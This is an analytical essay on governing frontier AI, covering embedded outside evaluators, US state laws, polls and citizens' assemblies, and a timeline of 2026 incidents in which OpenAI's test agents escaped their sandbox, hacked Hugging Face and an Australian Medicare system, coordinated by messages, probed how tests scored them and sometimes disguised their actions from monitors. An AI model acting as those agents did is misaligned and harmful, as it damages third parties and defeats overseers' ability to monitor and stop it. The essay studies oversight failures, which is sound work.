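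*AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could remove much of the worry about a single dominant one. Suppose each project's chief has a 2% chance of trying to use its AI system to seize power. With five projects, the chance that at least one chief tries is almost 10%. But that chief would face four rivals with similar systems, while the chief of a single project would face none. Having several projects is therefore safer only if the rivals would notice the attempt in time and could stop it.

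Forethought points out that a single project also makes secret loyalties harder to find. The project would know far more than outsiders about how to plant and detect them, and its own AI systems might be doing the audits.

One compromise is for a single project to train the models while several companies adapt them and sell access. This would limit the project's commercial power and let more people use its work. But every product would come from the same original model, so a loyalty planted in that model could reach all of them.

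Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* calls a project shared between countries the most desirable feasible option, though its author isn't confident of this and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Foreign partners would make it harder for one president to take over, but needing their agreement would also make it harder for the project to act quickly.

### Evaluators inside the companies

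The clearest recent attempt to open AI companies to outsiders is to embed outside researchers in them as evaluators. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to give these evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its first arrangement on that scale on October 15. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

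The company encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In return, the team must not share its work with other METR researchers, even those with their own Anthropic projects.

OpenAI announced four pilots on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with two of Anthropic's arrangements.

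| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The section of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
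| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly resist control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; company-approved staff contacts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi adds that an evaluator's main job should be to check whether OpenAI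 follows its own safety commitments, and that none of the four pilots does this.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilots do give outsiders real evidence, including unreleased models and training data. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Under the pilot's terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives the company a little more reason not to stay silent.

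Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them believe it was for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, saying they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, employees who saw the dismissals will probably hesitate to volunteer doubts.

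Who pays evaluators and who chooses them are problems at both companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they examine. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is better placed, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but a company can still decide not to invite it back.

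### What the evaluators have found so far

METR published its first high-access assessment of Anthropic on November 5. The assessment took 11 weeks, so it began before Amodei's pledge. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI, used mainly to assist human researchers, who still controlled the work. It also revealed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

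Staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure is less reliable than the 1.9 because it comes from informal polls and interviews. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The faster rate also has a weakness, because it comes from Anthropic's version of a capability index.

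METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR share its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, because an account of how AI speeds up research could help a rival do the same. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, much as the public has to trust legislators who have read a classified file. A second evaluator with the same access could check that judgement without publishing the confidential information.

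METR could not have stopped the training of any of the three models. The assessors in OpenAI's pilots can't stop training either, and their first findings may take some time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, and Apollo's four-month pilot would end in about March 2027 if it began when it was announced.

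## Accountability to the public

METR and other outside evaluators learn far more about frontier AI systems than they can publish, so most people depend on someone else to judge whether a system's controller is behaving well. A controller could owe the public four things: information about what it is doing, a say before it acts, a remedy if it does harm, and the power to remove whoever made the decision. Each is worth less without the others. Information, for example, is less useful to voters who can't remove anyone. American law on frontier AI mostly gives the public information.

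### What companies must publish and report

California's SB 53 requires large companies to publish a safety framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

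The public learns much less about incidents. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports. From January 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymous, combined information, from which Californians might learn how many incidents companies reported, but not which companies reported them.

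Developers will have to report few incidents. For example, a developer whose model breaks into three businesses and does $200 million of damage, without hurting anyone, has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

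New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline and higher penalties for repeat offenders. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What large companies publish | Safety framework; risk summaries with each new model | Their safety protocols |
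| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The shorter deadline is useful mainly because other companies may have the same flaw. The deadline helps them only if the state warns them, which it can do without naming the company that reported the flaw.

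Illinois' SB 315 goes further than California's SB 53 by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. SB 53 only requires a company to disclose how far outsiders were involved, so a company could comply by stating that no outsider had checked anything. Two California laws from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the auditors themselves. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's first draft of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let anyone report them for misconduct. A register like this may keep out the worst auditors, but it doesn't require companies to hire an auditor.

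### Who can get a remedy

In California, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework. Each company writes its own framework, so a company that makes precise promises is easier to sue for breaking them than one that makes vague promises. A company with undemanding rules can also easily pass an audit of its compliance with the framework. A legislature could fix this by setting a minimum standard for what frameworks must promise.

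Members of the public can report an incident to the emergency services office, but the office doesn't have to review their reports. Safety employees are better off because they can sue if the company punishes them for a protected report, and can recover their lawyers' fees. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway.

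Everyone else has to rely on ordinary law, such as a claim for negligence. Families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's suicide have brought such claims against OpenAI since August 2025, and they at least know which product their relative was using. Someone who falls ill from a virus that a stranger designed with an AI system's help may never find out which company's system it was. A published framework could help people who do identify the company, because their lawyers can show a jury if the company ignored its own rule.

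OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law accepts that companies should remain accountable for severe harms, and opposes "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". This position still allows partial protection, so it matters whether a bill would give certified or audited companies a defence against lawsuits. Such a defence gives companies a reason to accept audits, but makes it harder for injured people to recover damages.

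### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can replace state laws with a federal one, but in July 2025 senators voted 99–1 to drop a plan that would have held back state regulation of AI for years. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so AI companies still have to comply with state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes. A year later, AP reported that lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.

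OpenAI wants Congress to adopt what the state laws have in common and add federal testing and yearly audits. Congress would then override state laws on the same frontier risks, while states could still regulate matters such as child protection. This is a reasonable way to handle dangers that cross state borders, and 50 different incident forms would take time from people who should be fixing the incident. But a company could also support an override because it hopes the federal law will be weaker than the state laws it replaces. Much depends on what the federal law contains and whether it is passed before the state laws are overridden.

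SB 53 already includes a provision that would reduce some duplicate state and federal reporting. If California's emergency services office finds a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, a company can satisfy California by following the federal rule. The state could withdraw its approval if the federal rule no longer met that standard. But SB 53 also overrides local authority by barring California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

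If Congress does override state laws, it should let state attorneys general enforce the federal law, as it did with children's online privacy. Otherwise one federal department could decide that nobody gets a remedy.

### Whom people want in charge

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Most Americans already held this view before the summer's incidents, with 71% saying much the same in a poll on May 9–11 (YouGov, 2026).

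Polls are less helpful on who should control AI, because the answers depend on the question asked. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reported a RAND survey. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control. Fox News polled voters twice, and the results appear in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania published the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

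| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | March–April 2025; 2,000 adults | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | None of the above, then partnerships |
| Future of Life Institute | September 29–October 5, 2025; 2,000 adults | "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific bodies, national regulators, independent scientific bodies; AI companies fourth |
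| Balara, for Fox News | December 12–15, 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee or regulate AI | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026; 1,330 adults | Whether federal or state government "should take the lead on regulating" AI | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Balara, for Fox News | May 15–18, 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Who should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |

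The December Fox poll is the most useful because it separates the states, Congress and the president. The tech industry came first with 28%, but the government answers together got 61%. The same voters can therefore appear to want either industry or government in charge, depending on how a pollster groups the answers.

That 61% was split among the branches, so a politician can't read it as support for his own. No branch got much more than a quarter, and the president, who controls the current federal review, got 11%. Most polls don't let people distinguish between branches. In the summer of 2026, 68% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that "the government" had done too little to regulate AI, which could mean they wanted a law from Congress, a stricter president or an independent agency. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group,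 found that 84% agreed Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. People who want the president to address that risk could also agree with that statement.

Public opinion on the role of the states is just as hard to determine. In the Annenberg figures, people preferred the federal government to the states by more than three to one. Public Citizen (2026), which opposes federal override, cites a poll in which voters trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one. Both results can be true, because someone may think AI is a national problem but distrust the current federal government. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), another advocacy group, found that 57% wanted states to be able to pass AI laws and 24% wanted to stop them. Its question first mentioned Trump's executive order, which probably led some people to answer based on their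 opinion of Trump.

People can also hold companies responsible for AI without trusting them to make decisions about it. In May, 54% of voters assigned the tech industry a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI. But in Anthropic's own survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make key decisions, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. The two polls used different questions and samples, but the gap makes sense if people think a company should fix the harm it causes without wanting it to decide how much harm is acceptable.

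Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that people considered every option and trusted none. That would fit the September poll, in which about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. The RAND survey suggests one reason for the divisions. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a partnership between countries, while those more worried about China leaned towards the US government or private firms.

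### Asking people before deciding

A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people evidence and time to discuss a subject, then asks for recommendations, whereas a poll collects opinions from people who may never have thought about it. The usual model is Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, which considered abortion from 2016. It recommended changing the constitution, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. The assembly had influence because the government could put the assembly's recommendations to a binding vote.

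Early trials of public input on AI were not binding. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a test model on the results, and in 2024 it added one of the resulting principles, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its real models. Also in 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot spent three weekends on AI policy and gave their government recommendations that it did not have to follow.

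Taiwan's trial had more influence on policy. In March 2024, 447 citizens met online to discuss how to deal with scam advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. That July, the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. Officials were already under pressure to act, so the assembly was not the only cause of the law, but it gave them evidence that people would accept strict rules. Participants had also seen the scams on their own phones, which made the subject easier than whether to start a training run.

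Later exercises have mostly been consultations. The White House received more than 10,000 public comments in 2025 before it published its AI Action Plan, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones affected it. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its model specification. It found broad agreement, changed some passages where people disagreed and declined other changes. This was better than most consultations because OpenAI published its decisions, but the company chose the questions and kept the final say. Anthropic's staff wrote the new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts rather than from an assembly.

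None of these exercises concerned whether to train, release or shut down a frontier AI system. An assembly couldn't decide that within a day, but it could settle some of the questions beforehand, such as how much risk of a disaster is acceptable in return for faster medical research, or which instructions a company may never give a model in secret. A legislature could then require whoever controls the system to adopt the assembly's answers or publish reasons for refusing.

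### Removing the people who decide

Voters can remove legislators, and the November elections changed the majority in both chambers of Congress. But the results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because people also vote on taxes, immigration and everything else. In the September poll, four in ten people trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, so for roughly six in ten, AI was no reason to prefer one party.

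President Trump can't run again, so voters can punish him only through his party or by electing a Congress willing to impeach him. California and New York elect their attorneys general, which gives voters some control over how those states enforce their AI laws. Nobody outside a company elects its chief executive. Customers can move to a rival, but that does little about a model the company uses only internally. People in other countries will also live with these systems, but they can't vote out an American president or attorney general.

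### Whether voters can judge

The best argument against giving the public more power is that voters are badly placed to judge decisions about frontier AI, which are secret, technical and made quickly. The Future of Life Institute's survey provides some evidence for this. Just under half of the adults surveyed correctly judged whether AI can already deceive people, and fewer knew whether it can act to avoid being shut down. By Condorcet's theorem, asking more people makes the majority's answer less reliable when most of them are likely to be wrong.

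The institute also found that people who knew more about AI's abilities supported stricter regulation. Part of this link comes from the test's design. The institute's test counted it as correct to believe that AI can already deceive humans and resist shutdown, and anyone who believes that has a reason to want regulation. The finding is therefore limited evidence that informing the public would produce better decisions. People who called themselves experts were also unusually open to unrestricted development, so more familiarity with AI may not move everyone in the same direction.

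Voters can judge the rules for controlling a frontier AI system, such as whether one person may release a dangerous model alone, and whether the people in charge kept their promises. They don't have to judge the technical decisions. Similarly, jurors who couldn't perform an operation can decide whether a surgeon was negligent by listening to experts on both sides and noticing when a witness changes his story. Even when a decision is made quickly, people can still judge it a year later.

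This reply works only if voters can see the rules and find out what happened. A voter doesn't need to know how to test a model's hacking skills to judge an official who promised a test and then skipped it. But the secrecy of the federal review can keep voters from learning that the test was skipped.

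## How each controller acted in the OpenAI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Nobody told the agents to attack another company. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

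OpenAI and others later published enough dates to work out who could have acted and when.

| Date | Event | Who knew | Who could act, and how | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team | Management, by stopping the runs | No stop on record |
| June 27 | Security alarm in the research network | On-call staff | OpenAI staff, by ending the test | Let the test continue |
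| July 5–7 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service | Security staff | Management, by keeping the tests off | Repaired the service and resumed tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on its own systems | Cut off access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who did it | Police; OpenAI, by checking its agents | OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe |
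| July 20–25 | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face; the public from July 21 | Management, by shutting the model down | Stopped the test, then the model |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | The public | Management | Kept its largest run on hold |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators report | The public | Congress and federal agencies, under existing powers | Senators wrote two weeks later |
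| September 9 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | The public | A Senate subcommittee, by letter, hearing or subpoena | Asked 16 questions |
| September 20 | A research model gets limited internet access | OpenAI; the public from September 25 | Management | Paused training until October 1 |
| September 30 | Senate hearing; Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms a probe | The public | The Senate; the FTC, under consumer protection law | Heard witnesses; sent subpoenas in mid-October |

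### Two chances to stop the tests

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 dates the first warning to late May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages on a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled the later security incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. So OpenAI took 55 days from the first sighting to trace the attack, even though someone in the company already knew part of the explanation.

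Staff quickly traced the June 27 alarm to the right test and worked out that agents were misusing an internal service, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began 14 days later. The decision to let the test continue was wrong, though it may have looked reasonable at the time. Outsiders don't know how many similar alarms had come to nothing.

What happened the next week is harder to excuse. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took the service offline the same day, repaired it and told its maker about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. Waiting another week would have delayed some of OpenAI's research on a model it didn't plan to sell. A rule that made restarting harder than stopping would have helped, but only if whoever approved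 the restart had also heard from the team that saw the agents in May. Without that information, a second person might well have approved it too.

After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). This makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, whereas in June the default was to let the test run. OpenAI will therefore have to accept more pauses for false alarms. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

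### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on July 13, two days after they entered its main systems, according to Dubach. He counts 17,613 recorded actions in the company's timeline. Hugging Face published a notice on July 16 and reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

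OpenAI's own alarm, on July 19, was about agents attacking its systems, not Hugging Face's. While investigating, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials. On July 20 the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably looking at the same incident. If Hugging Face had kept quiet to protect its reputation, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21, so a reporting deadline that started on July 20, even one much shorter than California's 15 days, would have made no difference. The 48-hour notice to Congress that House Democrats have requested might have helped, depending on what counts as detecting an incident. If the 48 hours had started with the alarm on June 27, Congress would have heard by June 29, 12 days before the attack. But it would probably have received a dull report about odd network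 traffic, and someone would have had to recognise its importance.

Better monitoring would address slow discovery more directly. OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity, which explains why a company might skip it for tests it considers routine.

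### Shutting down one model and pausing the others

Management acted quickly once it knew whose agents were responsible. It stopped the hacking test at once, and staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work with the research model's family. On July 25 the company ended all training and use of the model itself. But on July 29, nine days after tracing the attack, it found and shut down another version from the same family. A shutdown drill could have revealed earlier that OpenAI didn't know where every version was running.

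OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, 29 days after it traced the attack, but the slowdown had already begun. The company had restricted its most capable models immediately after the incident, so most of the delay was in disclosing the slowdown rather than deciding on it. The pause had a second cause, early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to the attack alone.

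OpenAI moved staff to security and delayed its largest planned training run. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during the security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

In September the company reacted faster, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to September 20. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which implies that OpenAI paused training on the day of the discovery. Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* instead dates the decision to September 25, which would mean it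 took five days. OpenAI disclosed that same day that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. September 20 seems the more likely date for the pause, and September 25 was probably when the public heard about it.

OpenAI also restarted more carefully than in July. During the pause it used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training without live internet access. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it didn't disclose the restart until October 23, 22 days later. A senator or regulator who thought the restart premature would have learned of it too late to object.

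None of these accounts describes a decision by the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI wrote that its investigation and repairs were subject to review under its safety governance, which includes the committee, but did not report what the committee asked for or changed. The committee had no release to halt in July, because the research model was for internal use only. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well the committee uses its powers, but better evidence that a body set up to oversee releases can miss dangers that arise at other times.

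### What outside investigators could establish

On August 26, METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent successfully disguised some of what it did, though on a small scale.

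These findings let Congress ask about more than OpenAI's own account. METR accepted no payment for the work, and the investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they marked. But they looked mostly at July 7–13, dates that OpenAI chose, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title. The warnings in May and June and the decision to resume testing fell outside that period. The investigators also didn't review how OpenAI had handled the incident or establish when it first knew about it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

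Their report is good evidence about the agents but almost none about the people in charge. OpenAI supplied some of the missing evidence by publishing its own mistakes, such as the advice not to stop the test on June 27. Without that admission, outsiders could easily have concluded that OpenAI knew nothing before July 19.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't offer it. This model is better than a six-day visit by invitation, because the party under investigation shouldn't choose which week to examine. Such an investigation would probably have taken longer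 than the 37 days between July 20 and the published reports. Investigators could publish a short early account of what failed, then a full one, so that other companies wouldn't have to wait for the full report.

METR wants companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face one systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, METR says, independent researchers would lead or at least review those investigations. In October, METR and Redwood reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

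### Congress and the federal agencies

Some senators had an early chance to ask questions. Sam Altman was meeting them on July 29, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, to discuss its upcoming models, according to *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (Rozen, 2026). Hawley began a formal inquiry on September 9, 50 days after the disclosure but only 14 days after the two reports. The reports appear to have prompted the inquiry, since his letter relies heavily on METR's findings. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour, and asked for answers and records by October 1.

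Hawley asked about the right weeks in his letter, which sought OpenAI's policies and its handling of rogue behaviour, which the outside investigators had not examined. Another senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI responded to the senators by pointing to the detailed report it had already published.

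The subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, the day before the documents were due. Altman declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley argued at the hearing that companies should pay for damage their systems cause. Such liability might make OpenAI more careful next time, but it would do little for oversight of the training that resumed the following day. A subpoena for Altman or for the June records would have tested the Senate's power over a company, which an invitation he was free to decline did not.

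One obvious option for the federal executive was an export-control order like the one in June over Fable 5's possible jailbreak. The public record shows no such order against OpenAI in July, after its agents had broken into another company. An order after July 25 would have achieved little, because OpenAI had already stopped the model. Still, the different responses in June and July suggest that the use of this power depends more on officials' choices than on how much harm a model has done. In September, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

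The other route was the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It had taken its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, and it confirmed its investigation on September 30, 71 days after the disclosure. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The subpoenas allowed a federal body to compel evidence that Hawley had requested by letter.

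Consumer protection law is hard to apply to the July attack, because OpenAI hadn't sold the research model to anyone and reported no effect on customer data. The FTC may have a better case if OpenAI misled customers about its safeguards. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that companies should be liable for harm their products cause, and has compared AI to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. But nobody had told the agents to do what they did at Hugging Face, so the FTC would need an argument based on how OpenAI supervised them.

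On September 29, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It did not seek money, but asked for an order barring the company's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". In October, eight state attorneys general sued over consumer protection. A court order could bind OpenAI more firmly than a senator's letter, but it would come long after the events that prompted it.

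By early December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no law in response, and AP expected any new guardrails to come from the next Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had secretly tested four chatbots and reported in November that all of them eventually gave information useful for planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI objected that the tests were months old and used an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, planned hearings for the new Congress. Congress will need faster tests if it wants to question executives about current models.

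### The Medicare incident and the three kinds of delay

On June 18, OpenAI's agents accessed a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on September 10, and a parliamentary hearing followed on October 6.

These dates alone don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the access and how much came after. OpenAI began a broad review of its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face attack in July, and by October 23 it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. OpenAI didn't trace the July attack until July 20, so if it found the Medicare access through that review, at least 32 of the 84 days passed before it knew. It may then have known for up to 52 days before telling anyone, time that Australia's government could have used to check its systems.

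| From | To | Days | Main kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting by an OpenAI team | OpenAI traces the attack | 55 | Discovery |
| Alarm on June 27 | Attack begins | 14 | Decision |
| Attack begins | OpenAI traces it | 9 | Discovery |
| OpenAI traces the attack | Public disclosure | 1 | Disclosure |
| OpenAI traces the attack | End of all training and use of the model | 5 | Decision |
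| OpenAI traces the attack | Announcement of the training pause | 29 | Disclosure |
| OpenAI traces the attack | Full reports | 37 | Disclosure |
| Public disclosure | Hawley's inquiry | 50 | Decision |
| Public disclosure | Senate hearing | 71 | Decision |
| Training restarts on October 1 | Public disclosure | 22 | Disclosure |
| Medicare access | Australian government learns of it | 84 | Discovery and disclosure |
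| Australian government learns of it | Parliamentary hearing | 26 | Decision |

A legal deadline for telling victims and regulators can speed up disclosure, but it doesn't help with an attack the company hasn't noticed. Detecting one requires monitoring, logs that staff read, and a duty to pass warnings between teams. Naming the person who must act and making stopping the default help with slow decisions. An oversight committee would have done little about the 55 days, because its members would have relied on the same staff who failed to pass the warning on. It could have been more useful on July 7, when OpenAI had time to think before restarting the tests.

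The Australian hearing came much sooner after the government was told than the Senate hearing did after OpenAI's disclosure, but this is weak evidence that Australia's parliament is the better overseer. The Medicare incident involved a government service, while Hugging Face is a private company. The Senate was also in recess for part of August and September.

OpenAI supplied most of the dates about its own conduct, and nobody outside the company has confirmed all of them. It also disclosed more than it had to, so a company that discloses less could look better by the same measures. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. If each company had to record when an employee first saw a problem, who could have stopped it and when somebody did, investigators could compare those incidents and find out how often staff let a test continue without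 anything going wrong.
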